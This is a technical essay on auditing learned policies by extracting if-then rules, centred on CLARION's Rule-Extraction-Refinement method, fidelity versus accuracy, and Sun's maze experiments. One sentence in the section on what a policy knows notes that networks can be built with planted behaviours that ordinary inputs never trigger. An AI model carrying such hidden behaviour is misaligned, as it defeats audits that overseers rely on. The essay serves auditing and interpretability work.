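# Auditing a Learned Policy by Extracting Explicit Rules: What CLARION's Method Offers

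## The question and the terms it needs

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if-then statements that a person can read. It could be used for auditing. Suppose a company has trained a network to steer a small robot through a warehouse, and an auditor has to sign off on it. The robot does well on the test routes, but the auditor also wants a page of rules showing what the network has learned to do at a junction, at a dead end, or with the goal in view. CLARION, a computer model of human skill learning that Ron Sun began in the 1990s, forms such rules while it trains, so it is a natural place to look for a method.

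Without the rules, the auditor has little evidence to work with. Liu (2026) points out in *Auditability Is Not One Property* that a stored network is an opaque function and that a training log is evidence only that a procedure ran. Test scores are also insufficient, because two networks with the same score can act differently in the same situation.

### Policies, values and rules

The early CLARION work includes an agent simple enough to illustrate most of the definitions. *Bottom-up Skill Learning in Reactive Sequential Decision Tasks* (Sun, Peterson and Merrill, 1996) places this agent in a simple maze. It has three sensors, for its left, front and right, and each registers a wall, an opening or the goal, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conceivable sensor readings. The agent has no other information about where it is. It can move forward, turn left or turn right.

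A *policy* is a function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes, or to probabilities over actions. One entry in a policy for the maze maps "wall ahead, opening on the left" to "turn left."

The maze agent's network outputs three *Q-values*, one per action. A Q-value $Q(x,a)$ is the network's estimate of the total discounted future reward from taking action $a$ in state $x$. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, hitting a wall gives −0.1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. So a move that reaches the goal at once is worth 1, and a move that leaves three more is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73.

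Training moves $Q(x,a)$ towards the target $r + 0.9 \max_b Q(y,b)$, where $r$ is the reward just received and $y$ is the next state. If the network gives "forward" a value of 0.5, the move brings no reward, and the best action in the next state has a value of 0.9, training raises the estimate from 0.5 towards $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

To get from Q-values to a policy, the agent draws an action at random, with better actions more likely:

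$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)/\alpha}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how random the choice is. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the setting in the maze, Q-values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give probabilities of roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. This randomness complicates an audit because a rule that names one action cannot match a policy that sometimes takes another. The usual fix is to describe the deterministic policy that always takes the network's top-ranked action, as Liu does in stating the audit problem.

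The eight hidden units between the sensors and the Q-values are hard to interpret because they form a *distributed representation*, in which each item is coded as a pattern over many units. For example, a wall ahead might produce high activity in units 2, 3 and 7, while unit 3 is also active for an opening on the right. *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning* (Slusarz and Sun, 2001) describes such units as "generally not individually meaningful". It adds that knowledge in this form is hard to reach, but that indirect processes can still access it by transforming it. Rule extraction is one such process.

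An *if-then rule* pairs a condition on the observation with an action, such as "if the front is open, move forward". The *rule vocabulary* is the set of features and logical forms that rules may use. In the maze, it could be the three sensors, their three values, and the words "and" and "or". This vocabulary cannot express a rule about narrow corridors, even if narrowness strongly affects what the network does. The vocabulary is chosen before any rules are written, and it limits what an audit can find.

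### What a policy can be said to know

"What has it learned?" can mean at least three things, and a rule list that answers one may be useless for another.

A policy's knowledge can mean what the policy does on given inputs. For example, a robot turns right at a certain junction, and anyone can check this by putting it there. Most rule extraction aims at knowledge in this sense.

It can also mean how the network computes its actions. Two networks may take the same action on all 27 maze readings, one because an internal signal tracks whether the way ahead is clear, and the other because training fixed a separate answer for each reading. Watching the agent on those readings can't distinguish the two networks. Liu makes the same distinction between describing a policy and explaining what caused its decision, and refuses to cite a result about one as evidence about the other.

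Finally, a network may hold information that it does not act on. Suppose the warehouse robot has a camera, and an engineer finds that activity in the hidden units differs reliably between day and night, although the robot drives the same way in both. Even an accurate list of the robot's actions will omit this difference, because no action depends on it. The difference may still matter to an auditor, since information that does not affect the robot's actions on the test routes could affect them elsewhere, and researchers have built networks with planted behaviours that ordinary inputs never trigger.

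### A rule list that is always right and often wrong about the network

Take ten of the maze readings and say that one action is correct in each. Here are three rules, applied in order, so that the first one that fits decides:

1. If the front is open or is the goal, move forward.
2. If the left is open or is the goal, turn left.
3. Otherwise, turn right.

The table sets these rules beside an invented network.

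| | Left | Front | Right | Correct action, and the rules' action | Network's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wall | open | wall | forward | forward |
| 2 | open | open | wall | forward | forward |
| 3 | wall | open | open | forward | **turn right** |
| 4 | open | open | open | forward | **turn right** |
| 5 | open | wall | wall | turn left | turn left |
| 6 | wall | wall | open | turn right | turn right |
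| 7 | wall | wall | wall | turn right | turn right |
| 8 | wall | goal | wall | forward | forward |
| 9 | goal | wall | wall | turn left | turn left |
| 10 | goal | wall | open | turn left | **turn right** |

*Accuracy* is how often an output is right for the task, whatever the network does. The rules are right on 10 out of 10 inputs and the network on 7. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the extracted summary gives the same output as the network, which here is 7 out of 10. (Liu uses "fidelity" to mean whether a log matches what actually ran.) The rules are a perfect guide to the maze, but they fail badly as an audit because they miss the behavior behind the three disagreements, which is that the network turns right whenever there is an opening on the right, even when the goal is on its left.

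Adding one more rule at the top of the list, "if the right is open, turn right", makes the list match the network in all ten states. The list's accuracy drops to 70%, but it is more useful to an auditor because it now reproduces the network's mistakes. Revising a rule list until it performs well risks removing the defects it was supposed to reveal.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs are counted. If readings 3, 4 and 10 together make up 2% of the steps in ordinary runs, the original three rules score 98% on a log of those runs. The fault barely lowers the score, even though the network has not changed.

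*Coverage* is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. The three-rule list has full coverage only because its last line begins with "otherwise". Without that line, no rule applies to readings 6 and 7, and coverage drops to 80%. High coverage is easy to achieve, because a catch-all rule provides it whether or not the rule is true of the network.

*Compactness* is the length of the list, counted in rules and in conditions per rule. If the possible observations are finite and the vocabulary can distinguish them, giving each observation its own rule always produces a faithful list. For the maze, that list has 27 rules, which an auditor could read, but with nine such sensors it would have 19,683. The auditor wants a list that is both faithful and short, and such a list may not exist.

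*Mechanistic faithfulness*, which concerns the second sense of knowing, is agreement between the summary and the computation inside the network. Experimenters test it by changing that computation. The four-rule list has perfect fidelity on the ten readings, but the network may not contain anything that corresponds to the list's first rule. To check, an experimenter could show the network reading 3, find the internal activity that seems to encode the opening on the right, and replace it with the activity that a wall there would produce. If the rule describes the mechanism, the network should now move forward, as it does on reading 1. If it still turns right, either the experimenter has picked the wrong activity or the rule matches the behaviour but not its cause.

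### Three ways to obtain the rules

One way to extract rules is to read them off the network's weights. Suppose a unit that pushes the agent forward receives +3 when the front is open and −4 when the right is open, and switches on when its total exceeds 2. An open front alone gives 3, so the unit switches on. If the right is open as well, the total is −1 and the unit stays off. The rule is therefore "if the front is open and the right is not, move forward". This method is attractive because the rule comes from inside the network. It is harder to apply to real units, which take many inputs with graded weights and, in a distributed representation, feed other units that don't correspond to named concepts.

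An auditor can also treat the finished network as a black box, showing it all 27 readings, recording its 27 actions, and searching for the shortest list of rules that reproduces them. This targets fidelity directly. Nobody can try every input to a network with a camera, so the result in that case depends on which inputs the auditor samples. Querying also gives no direct evidence about the network's mechanism.

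CLARION takes the remaining route and learns the rules alongside the network during training, so there is nothing left to extract at the end. In this procedure, called Rule-Extraction-Refinement, the program writes a rule linking the state to the action when the network's action succeeds, then widens, narrows or deletes the rule in response to later experience. But the network keeps changing after a rule is added, so a rule that was true of the network at first may no longer be true a thousand steps later.

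### Skill without statable rules

The two-part design comes from psychology. In *Implicit Learning*, Reber, Batterink and colleagues trace the term "implicit learning" to a 1967 report by Arthur Reber on artificial grammars. In these experiments, people memorise strings of letters that look arbitrary but are generated by a small set of rules. They are then told that rules exist and sort new strings by whether they follow them. People typically get about 65% right, compared with 50% for guessing, and have trouble explaining how they do it.

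Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, in effect audited such people. They asked volunteers to state every rule and strategy they had used, then applied the stated rules mechanically to the same test strings, giving a string a score of one half when no rule applied. Volunteers who had studied only grammatical strings had scored 65%, while their stated rules scored 55%.

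Prompting drew out knowledge that the volunteers' free reports had missed. When the experimenters showed them the beginning of a string and asked of each letter whether it could come next, their answers predicted a score of 63%, close to what they had achieved. Dienes and colleagues therefore treat the poor free reports as only suggestive evidence of a separate implicit store, since people may recall less when nothing prompts them. Whether or not such a store exists, how much knowledge an auditor can extract depends heavily on how they ask for it.

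What the volunteers had learned is also in doubt. Perruchet and Pacteau (1991), in *Implicit Acquisition of Abstract Knowledge About Artificial Grammar*, argue that familiarity with pairs and triples of letters accounts for performance on the standard tests. If so, a psychologist who credited the volunteers with the grammar's rules would be describing the task rather than what they had learned, the same mistake as in the three-rule list for the maze.

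The other line of evidence concerns control. In a task that Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent used, a person runs a simulated sugar factory by choosing the number of workers. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give its equation:

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1}$$

$P$ is output in thousands of tons and $W$ is workers in hundreds. Both are held between 1 and 12, and on about two-thirds of trials the result shifts by one unit at random. After an output of 5,000 tons, 800 workers produce 11,000 tons if there is no random shift. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, found that practice made people better at controlling systems of this sort but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers, but it improved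 their control only when they also had to talk through what they were doing.

Berry and Broadbent had also found that better controllers tended to give worse answers. Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than two opposed kinds of learning. Someone who controls the factory well keeps it near the target and so sees few of its 144 combinations of state and input, while the questionnaire samples from all of them. Their experiments supported the predicted pattern, within limits. Auditors of skilled policies will probably have the same problem, because a competent robot's logs contain very little about the situations it has learned to avoid.

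### CLARION's two levels

Sun, then at the University of Alabama, built CLARION with Todd Peterson and Edward Merrill to model how people learn a skill before they can put it into words. The field usually assumed that people start with instructions and turn them into skill through practice. The name stands for Connectionist Learning with Adaptive Rule Induction ON-line. Its bottom level is a neural network with a distributed representation, and it holds *implicit knowledge*, meaning knowledge in the network's weights. The top level holds *explicit knowledge*, meaning rules that can be stated, in a form where each unit has a clear meaning. *Bottom-up learning* derives explicit knowledge from implicit knowledge. *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, a tutorial by Sun, Helie and Wilson, describes this as a kind of "reconstruction of implicit knowledge", which is a weaker claim than calling it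 a readout.

Both levels influence the agent's next action. An auditor therefore has to decide whether the rules should describe the network alone or the whole agent, whose actions depend partly on those rules.

Sun and colleagues wanted explicit rules to guide the agent in new situations, speed up its learning, and pass what it had learned to other agents. These purposes require rules that work, but they don't require rules that reproduce the network's mistakes. CLARION changes its test for keeping or dropping a rule during training. At first the test uses the reward that the action brought, and in the last phase it uses whether the network's Q-value for the action is close to the highest in that state. The last test ties a rule to the network's ranking of actions, but only loosely, since an action's Q-value can be close to the highest without being the highest.

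## How CLARION turns successful actions into rules

CLARION's rules and its network use the same description of the situation. *The Action-Centered Subsystem*, a set of teaching slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun, breaks each situation into pairs of a dimension and a value, such as (front, open). At the bottom level, every pair has its own input node in the network. The maze agent would need nine, three for each sensor. Activity passes from the input nodes through the hidden units to one output node for each action, which gives that action's Q-value. *Backpropagation* trains the network by working backwards from the error at an output node and changing each weight according to its part in the error.

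At the top level, a *chunk* is a named set of dimension-value pairs. The slides give the example table-1: (size, large)(color, white)(number-of-legs, 4). Each chunk has its own node, which links down to the nodes for its pairs. A rule joins a condition chunk to an action chunk. In the maze, for example, the condition (left, wall)(front, open)(right, wall) might lead to the action "move forward". A condition can accept several values on one dimension, such as a wall or an opening on the left, so that the rule applies more widely.

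These links run to the network's inputs and outputs but not to any hidden unit, so the rule vocabulary has no terms for anything the network computes in between.

### One decision

CLARION repeats the same cycle at every step. Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1998), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning*, set it out as follows:

1. The agent observes the state $x$.
2. The network computes a Q-value for each action.
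3. The program finds the rules that match $x$ and the actions they recommend.
4. The agent combines the two levels' values and draws an action $a$.
5. The agent carries out the action and observes the next state $y$ and any reward $r$.
6. Q-learning adjusts the network's weights.
7. Rule-Extraction-Refinement (RER) updates the rules.

To combine the levels, CLARION gives each action the score $w_1 v + w_2 q$, where $q$ is the action's Q-value and $v$ is 1 if a rule recommends the action and 0 if none does. The agent then samples an action using the same exponential formula as before, with these scores in place of the Q-values.

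If the Q-values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from the earlier example belong to moving forward, turning left and turning right, an agent without rules moves forward 67% of the time and turns left 24% of the time. Suppose a rule then recommends turning left, with the weights from Slusarz and Sun's model of the sugar factory, 0.2 for the rules and 0.8 for the network. The scores become 0.72, 0.84 and 0.56. The agent now moves forward 22% of the time and turns left 73% of the time, although the network's Q-values have not changed.

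In the 1998 model, the program sets the weights itself by *probability matching*, which the slides define as weighting each level in proportion to its success rate. The balance between rules and network can therefore shift during training. In other methods the slides describe, the agent picks one level at random at each step, or a negative conclusion at the top level vetoes an action that the network recommends. With a veto in place, watching the agent would not reveal the network's own choice.

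### Creating a rule

RER can create a rule from a single step. It does so if no existing rule covers the step and the step passes this test:

$$r + \gamma \max_b Q(y,b) - Q(x,a) > \text{threshold}$$

The left-hand side is the network's *prediction error*, the Q-learning target minus the network's current estimate, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A step passes if it went better than the network's estimate by more than the threshold.

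In the earlier training example, the network rated "forward" at 0.5 and the target was 0.81, so the prediction error was 0.31. Because this exceeds a threshold of 0.1, RER creates a rule whose condition copies all the sensor values in $x$ and whose action is "forward".

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of systems of this kind, describes bottom-up extraction as making "a successful implicit regularity explicit". The rule does come from a successful action, but a single step is hardly a regularity. The network may not even favor the action, because the test applies to whatever action the agent performed, and the agent draws its actions at random. With the Q-values above, an agent without rules turns right 9% of the time. If one of those turns leads to a state worth 1, the prediction error is $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$, and RER creates a rule for turning right in a state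 where the network ranks that action last. Training then raises the network's estimate for turning right, but probably only part of the way to 0.9, so "forward" still has the highest estimate.

### Widening, narrowing and deleting

A new maze rule covers only one of the 27 sensor readings. To find out whether it could cover more, RER counts the steps on which the state fitted condition $C$ and the agent took action $a$. The number of these steps with a good result is $PM_a(C)$, the *positive matches*, and the number without one is $NM_a(C)$, the *negative matches*. "Good" again means that a prediction error exceeded a threshold, although the 1998 paper prints this version of the test without $\gamma$.

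RER keeps the same counts for every variation of the condition made by adding or removing one value in one dimension. A new maze rule has six wider variations, because the rule could accept either of two more values for each of its three sensors.

RER then compares conditions by their *information gain*:

$$IG(A,B) = \log_2 \frac{PM_a(A)+1}{PM_a(A)+NM_a(A)+2} - \log_2 \frac{PM_a(B)+1}{PM_a(B)+NM_a(B)+2}$$

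Each fraction is a success rate. Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator, known as the Laplace estimator, pulls estimates from small samples towards one half, so one success in one attempt counts as 2/3 and not as 100%. The gain is positive if the action succeeds more often under condition $A$ than under condition $B$.

Here are some invented counts for the action "move forward". The match-all condition fits every state, so its success rate shows how well moving forward works in general.

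| Condition | Positive | Negative | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule: left wall, front open, right wall | 7 | 1 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Match-all: any state | 30 | 30 | 31/62 = 0.50 |
| Widened rule: left wall or open, front open, right wall | 11 | 1 | 12/14 ≈ 0.86 |

RER widens a rule if the rule's gain over the match-all condition exceeds a first threshold and some wider variation has a gain over the current rule above zero. Here, the current rule's gain over match-all is $\log_2(0.80/0.50)$, or about 0.68, and the widened rule's gain over the current rule is $\log_2(0.857/0.80)$, or about 0.10. If the first threshold is below 0.68, both requirements are met and the widened rule replaces the current one.

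(The slides print the information gain with $A$'s total in both denominators, which must be a misprint. Taken literally, it would give the current rule a gain of −1.95 over match-all, so a good rule would look like a terrible one.)

RER narrows a rule if its gain over match-all is below a second threshold and some narrower variation does better. The narrower variation then replaces the rule. For example, a rule with 2 positive and 6 negative matches has an adjusted success rate of 0.30 and a gain of about −0.74, which is then compared with the threshold. RER has no separate test for deletion. It deletes a rule when narrowing leaves a condition that no state can match, which happens when a value is removed from a new rule, because a new rule accepts only one value per sensor.

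When a rule widens, it may cover narrower rules already on the list. RER moves these to what Sun and colleagues call a children list, and restores any that are needed if the wider rule later shrinks or is removed.

RER resets a rule's counts whenever the rule changes. In the slides' version, it also multiplies them by 0.9 at the end of each episode, so a match from ten episodes ago counts for about 0.35. Resetting and discounting the counts makes sense while the network is still changing, since old results may no longer apply. But an auditor reading the finished list may find a broad rule with almost none of the evidence that led to it.

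The slides illustrate widening with a task in which an X repeatedly appears in one of four positions and the learner must predict the next position. If the positions repeat in the order 1 2 3 2 3 4, RER may start with the rule 1 2 3 2 3 → 4. It can widen this to \* 2 3 2 3 → 4, where the star accepts any position, and then to \* 2 \* 2 3 → 4. Under the 1998 procedure, each star would take three widenings because RER adds one value at a time.

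A star can cover sequences the learner has never seen, so it doesn't show that the network ignores that position. As long as the sequence repeats without a break, only 1 comes before 2 3 2 3. The learner has no experience of 4 2 3 2 3, and the network might respond to it quite differently. The 1998 test would not allow the first star on such data, because a wider condition that matches the same steps has a gain of zero. For the star to appear, some irregular trials would have to supply extra matches, or the test would have to accept ties.

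Whether a rule can be widened without adding errors also depends on the task. In parity, changing any one input changes the correct answer, so every wider condition covers a case that the rule gets wrong.

### Disagreements that RER does not count

RER has a more basic problem as an audit method, because both of its counts cover only steps on which the agent took the rule's action. If the state fits the condition but the agent does something else, neither count changes, even though an auditor measuring fidelity needs those steps most.

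For the rule with 7 positive matches and 1 negative match, the agent may have met this combination of walls and openings 8 times and moved forward every time, or met it 100 times, moved forward 8 times and turned left 92 times. The counts are the same in both cases, so RER computes the same gains and widens the rule. But the rule correctly describes the agent's behavior in 100% of encounters in the first case and 8% in the second. The four extra positive matches that justified the wider condition could also have come from four visits or from fifty.

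RER estimates how well an action works when the agent tries it, not how often the network would choose it. A well-trained network will often choose the action a good rule recommends, because Q-learning also favors actions that work. But that agreement would come from both levels having learned the same task, and RER doesn't check whether they agree.

The difference is clearest when a network has a bad habit. The invented maze network described earlier turns right whenever there is an opening on the right, even when the goal is on its left. Suppose that in this state, with a wall in front, its values are 0.95 for turning right, 0.6 for turning left and 0.1 for moving forward. Turning right leads to a state with a value of 0.81, so the prediction error is $0.73 - 0.95 = -0.22$, and RER creates no rule. About 3% of the time, the agent happens to turn left. That leads to a state with a value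 of 1, so the prediction error is $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$, and RER creates the rule "turn left".

The auditor then reads a rule that describes the maze correctly but misdescribes the network, and CLARION extracts no rule from the network's habit. Q-learning would eventually correct such an obvious error, but an auditor is looking for errors that remain when training stops.

The new rule also changes the agent. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the chance of turning left rises from 3% to about 31%. The agent now reaches the goal from this state more often, and the network trains on that experience. Sun and colleagues intended this, because they built the rules to help the agent learn. In an audit, though, writing the rules alters the policy they are supposed to describe. An auditor could avoid this by setting the rules' weight to zero, or by separating the levels after training and running each on its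 own, as Sun and colleagues did in the maze.

RER uses the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the Q-values, but not the hidden units. If two networks compute the same Q-values differently throughout training, and the random draws are the same, they will produce identical rule lists. RER therefore can't provide evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. In *From Hybrid Systems to Hybrid Cognitive Architectures*, Sun calls this reconstruction of implicit knowledge "rational", which seems apt because the method keeps the actions worth taking.

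### When the network has finished learning

An auditor usually wants to examine a network at the end of its training, but the construction test is least informative then because Q-learning drives the prediction error towards zero. The error shrinks for every action that the agent tries often enough, including poor ones, because the network learns to predict their low values accurately.

The 1996 version of CLARION, by comparison, changed its criterion during training. For the first 3 episodes, Sun and colleagues judged each step by its immediate reward, for the next 20 by its prediction error, and for the last 37 by the difference between the action's Q-value and the highest Q-value in that state. The table applies all three criteria to a state with the goal on the left and a wall in front, assuming every Q-value has reached its exact value.

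| Action | Immediate reward | Settled Q-value | Prediction error | Distance below the highest Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left, towards the goal | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn right, away from the goal | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Move forward, into the wall | −0.1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.19 |

The immediate-reward criterion does not identify the correct move, because turning left earns nothing until the agent takes another step. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion does not account for sequences of actions. The prediction error is the same for all three actions. They say it shows whether a Q-value can improve further, and here none can. Only the distance criterion separates the correct turn from the other actions, provided the allowed distance is less than 0.17.

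The distance criterion is also the only one that would record a mistake the network has learned. For the network that overrates turning right, "turn right" has the highest Q-value, so it passes and becomes a rule. The 1996 version also deletes a rule after a counterexample to the case that the rule came from. In the last phase, a rule can therefore disappear if the agent takes its action in that case again after the action's Q-value has fallen too far below the highest one. For an audit, this makes the 1996 version better than the 1998 one, which relies on the prediction error throughout. It's still an imperfect match, because actions that rank second can pass too, and RER considers only actions that the agent has taken.

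Could a careful choice of threshold rescue the 1998 test? With a settled network in a predictable environment, there are three possibilities.

If the threshold is positive, say 0.2, no step passes, so RER creates no new rules. Existing rules collect only negative matches, but this doesn't remove them. Suppose a rule's recent record is 0 positive and 8 negative matches, and the match-all condition's is 0 and 60. Their adjusted success rates are 1/10 and 1/62, so the rule has a gain of about 2.6 over match-all and looks very successful, only because it applies less often. No wider variation can beat it, because extra negative matches only lower the rate. The list therefore stops changing, and the auditor reads a record of which actions beat the network's estimates at some earlier stage.

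With a **negative threshold**, such as −0.05, every step passes, including the one into the wall. RER creates a rule for each action the agent tries in each state, until the list recommends all three actions in every state. The rules then have no effect on behavior, because adding 0.2 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the auditor can learn from them only what the agent has tried.

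**A threshold of zero.** Small leftover errors in the Q-values decide which steps pass. These could favor any action.

Leaving out $\gamma$, as the 1998 paper does for the match counts, also gives odd results. In a settled network, the remainder is then 0.1 times the value of the next state. In the example, the remainder is 0.10 for turning left, 0.09 for hitting the wall and 0.08 for turning right. A threshold of 0.095 would select the correct turn here but reject the best move in states further from the goal, where the next state is worth less.

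In a random environment, such as a minefield with a new layout in every episode, the errors on single steps average out to about zero but never disappear. Some steps will therefore pass a positive threshold by luck, so CLARION has to use the match counts to decide which rules to keep.

This suggests that RER's rules date mainly from the period when the network was still improving. The number of rules also depends on the rule-learning thresholds. In their simulations of human learners, Sun and colleagues lowered these thresholds to represent people who had to explain their thinking, and raised them to represent people distracted by a second task. An auditor therefore can't tell from the length of a rule list whether the network has learned a lot or somebody chose a low threshold.

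### Rules that do not start from the network

Some rules at CLARION's top level come from sources other than RER. People can supply rules directly, which the slides call fixed rules. In *independent rule learning*, the program proposes rules itself, at random or in an order suited to the task, then tests them against experience.

Slusarz and Sun used this approach for the sugar factory. Their program first tries rules in which the output depends only on the current workforce. If it has to delete all of those, it tries rules based on the previous workforce, then rules that combine the current workforce with the previous output, and finally rules based on the previous workforce and an older output. The factory's own equation is of the third kind.

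A rule gets a positive match if it applies and the output is within one level of the target. This depends only on the reward, not the Q-values. The network affects which actions the agent takes, and therefore which rules get tested, but it is not used to propose or evaluate rules.

The factory's equation might therefore appear at the top level while the network below has learned something cruder, such as a few good responses to common outputs. An auditor could then mistake the equation for something the network had learned, when it only describes the factory. To interpret a rule, an auditor has to know whether it came from RER or was learned independently, because the two kinds can look identical.

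Sun compared the two methods on data Stanley and colleagues published in 1989. People controlled either the sugar factory or a simulated person governed by the same equation, and some of them had to explain their method after every ten trials. Sun fitted CLARION to the average scores with both kinds of rule, then with each kind alone. The mean squared error was 0.11 with both, 0.38 with independently learned rules and 1.23 with RER rules. Independently learned rules also had a lower error than RER rules in a second pair of runs that used one kind of rule at a time.

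The effect of explaining is more informative. In the factory, people who didn't have to explain averaged 1.97 on-target trials out of ten, and those who did averaged 2.57. With RER alone, the model's score rose only from 1.55 to 1.60. With independent rule learning alone, it rose too much, from 2.10 to 3.45. This is only a fit to group averages on two versions of one task. Still, it gives some reason to think that when people explain a skill, they partly make up hypotheses and test them. Their explanations would then be a poor guide to what they had already learned implicitly.

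### Language models at the bottom level

CLARION's networks from the 1990s were tiny, and Sun has since proposed replacing them with language models. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, Sun (2024) argues that such models correspond roughly to human intuition and instinct and could take over all of CLARION's implicit processes. The top level would prompt the model, check or correct its answers with explicit rules, and sometimes override it.

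Sun suggests two sources of rules for this design. CLARION could extract them from the model's reasoning through bottom-up learning, or someone could prompt the model to write them. Prompting is much easier, but it yields the model's own account of what it does. An auditor would have to check that account against the model's behavior, much as Dienes and colleagues checked their volunteers' stated rules. Sun leaves aside the use of *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text internally.

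Killian and Sun (2025), in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, predict a writer's personality from an essay, using a collection by Pennebaker and King. Their bottom level includes Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a sentence into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A window slides along the text, and a modified version of RER extracts rules about *n-grams*, which are runs of consecutive words. A hypothetical rule might link the phrase "I always worry" to a high score for anxiety.

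The work exists only as a conference abstract, which Killian and Sun presented online in June 2025 and again in July. The abstract describes the experiments as ongoing and reports "the potential for improved performance and increased explainability". It doesn't give the accuracy, the number of rules or how often the rules agree with the network. Killian and Sun don't seem to have published full results, as Sun's own publication list showed no paper with Killian as of March 2026.

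Fidelity would be the figure to look for in any later paper. Sentence-BERT's output depends on the whole sentence, so "I always worry" and "I don't always worry" can get different embeddings, while a rule about the words "always worry" treats them alike. The test for success also affects what the rules show. Wilson and colleagues allow RER to judge a step by its reward alone when feedback is immediate, and in personality prediction the natural reward is a correct label. Rules that pass this test would show which phrases go with which personality scores in the essays, but not whether Sentence-BERT relies on those phrases. Testing that would require changing the text and checking whether the network's prediction changes.

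## CLARION's rules compared with its network in a maze and a minefield

RER never checks whether its rules agree with the network, but an experimenter can run a similar check by switching off one level of a trained CLARION agent and testing how well the other performs alone. Sun and colleagues did this with their maze agent in 1996.

### Fifty runs in a maze

The agent has the three sensors and three moves described earlier. It always starts from the same place, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal. Sun and colleagues trained it for 60 episodes and repeated the training 50 times with different random seeds. Runs ended with an average of 6.3 to 9.1 rules, depending on the version of CLARION, so the lists were short enough for anyone to read.

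The comparison covered eight versions of CLARION and a network that learned without rules. Four versions combined the outputs of the rules and the network in a weighted sum. The other four used the rules on a random 60% or 80% of steps, and used the network on the rest and whenever no rule applied. Half the versions of each kind revised their rules by widening, narrowing, merging and deleting them, while the other half left every rule unchanged.

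The rules made learning much faster. Over the 60 episodes, the network without rules made 15,348 moves on average, while the versions with rules made roughly 4,600 to 6,500.

After training, Sun and colleagues counted the moves the agent needed to reach the goal when it used both levels, the network alone, or the rules alone. They then put the trained agents in a new, larger maze and counted again. The table gives the averages for four of the nine systems.

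| | First maze: both levels | Network alone | Rules alone | Larger maze: both levels | Network alone | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no rules | 149.00 | 149.00 | – | 1,681 | 1,681 | – |
| Rules on 60% of steps | 29.76 | 72.46 | 94.98 | 771 | 1,782 | 560 |
| Rules on 80% of steps | 10.78 | 36.22 | 13.48 | 492 | 1,290 | 234 |
| Rules on 80% of steps, with revision | 22.02 | 55.14 | 106.58 | 416 | 1,582 | 722 |

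In the 80% version without revision, the rules alone did almost as well as the whole system in the first maze, while the network alone took nearly three times as many moves as the rules. In the larger maze, the rules alone did better than the whole system, and the network alone took about five and a half times as many moves as the rules. An auditor who read these rules would greatly overestimate the network.

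The rules can also do worse than the network. In the 60% version, they did worse in the first maze (94.98 moves against 72.46) but much better in the larger one. Across all eight versions, the rules beat the network in four in the first maze and in all eight in the larger maze. The rules are therefore a different policy from the network's, and often a better one, but an auditor can't correct for the difference by assuming that the network is always somewhat worse.

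Averages over 50 runs are also weak evidence of how well any single list works, and an auditor normally has only one network and one list. A mean of 13.48 moves could come from 50 lists that work about equally well, or from 49 that take 8 moves and one that takes 282.

### Why a move count is not a fidelity score

Some of the gap may come from randomness in how the agent chooses its moves. Sun and colleagues don't say in the 1996 paper whether they turned this randomness off when they tested the network alone.

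The effect could be large. With the Q-values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from the earlier example, the agent takes the best action only about two times in three. Suppose the route to the goal is eight moves long and every wrong move undoes one correct move. The agent advances by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a step per move, so it needs about 24 moves, even though the network ranks the correct action first every time. An agent following a rule list with perfect fidelity to those top-ranked actions would arrive in eight.

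Similar move counts wouldn't show that the network and the rules agree, either. In one of the weighted-sum versions, the agent needed 67.18 moves in the first maze with the network alone and 64.66 with the rules alone. It might have taken the same actions in both cases, or it might have lost time at different junctions.

Another, simpler reason not to treat these numbers as fidelity is that they depend on the maze. The agent's only input is its sensor reading, so unless it kept learning during the tests, the network and the rules agreed on the same share of the 27 readings in both mazes. But in the 80% version without revision, the gap between them grew from 23 moves to 1,056, because the new maze changed how often each reading came up and how many moves a wrong turn added.

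Sun and colleagues could easily have measured the agreement directly by presenting all 27 readings to each trained network and comparing its top-ranked action with the one the rules recommend. For 50 runs of one version, that makes 1,350 comparisons.

None of the three conference papers on these experiments, from 1996, 1997 and 1998, reports such a comparison. Two longer journal papers followed. Sun (2001) gives their abstracts in a mailing-list announcement, *new papers on cognitive models available*. One abstract describes a match with human data, and the other describes experiments that "shed light on the advantages of the model". Neither mentions state-by-state agreement between the levels.

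The 1996 paper also doesn't specify what the agent does under the rules alone when no rule applies. This probably matters most for the versions without revision, where each rule copies one complete sensor reading. The 80% version averaged 7.28 such rules, so it covered at most about seven readings on average. If the maze has one goal that can't be on two sides of the agent at once, only 20 of the 27 readings can occur, and the rules still cover at most about 36% of them. The agent may rarely have met the uncovered readings, but if it did meet them and then moved at random or used the network, the figure of 13.48 partly reflects those moves.

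### Revision made the rules worse

The most successful list of rules in the study was therefore a partial lookup table that paired particular situations with actions. It contained no general rule about the maze, such as "move forward whenever the front is open".

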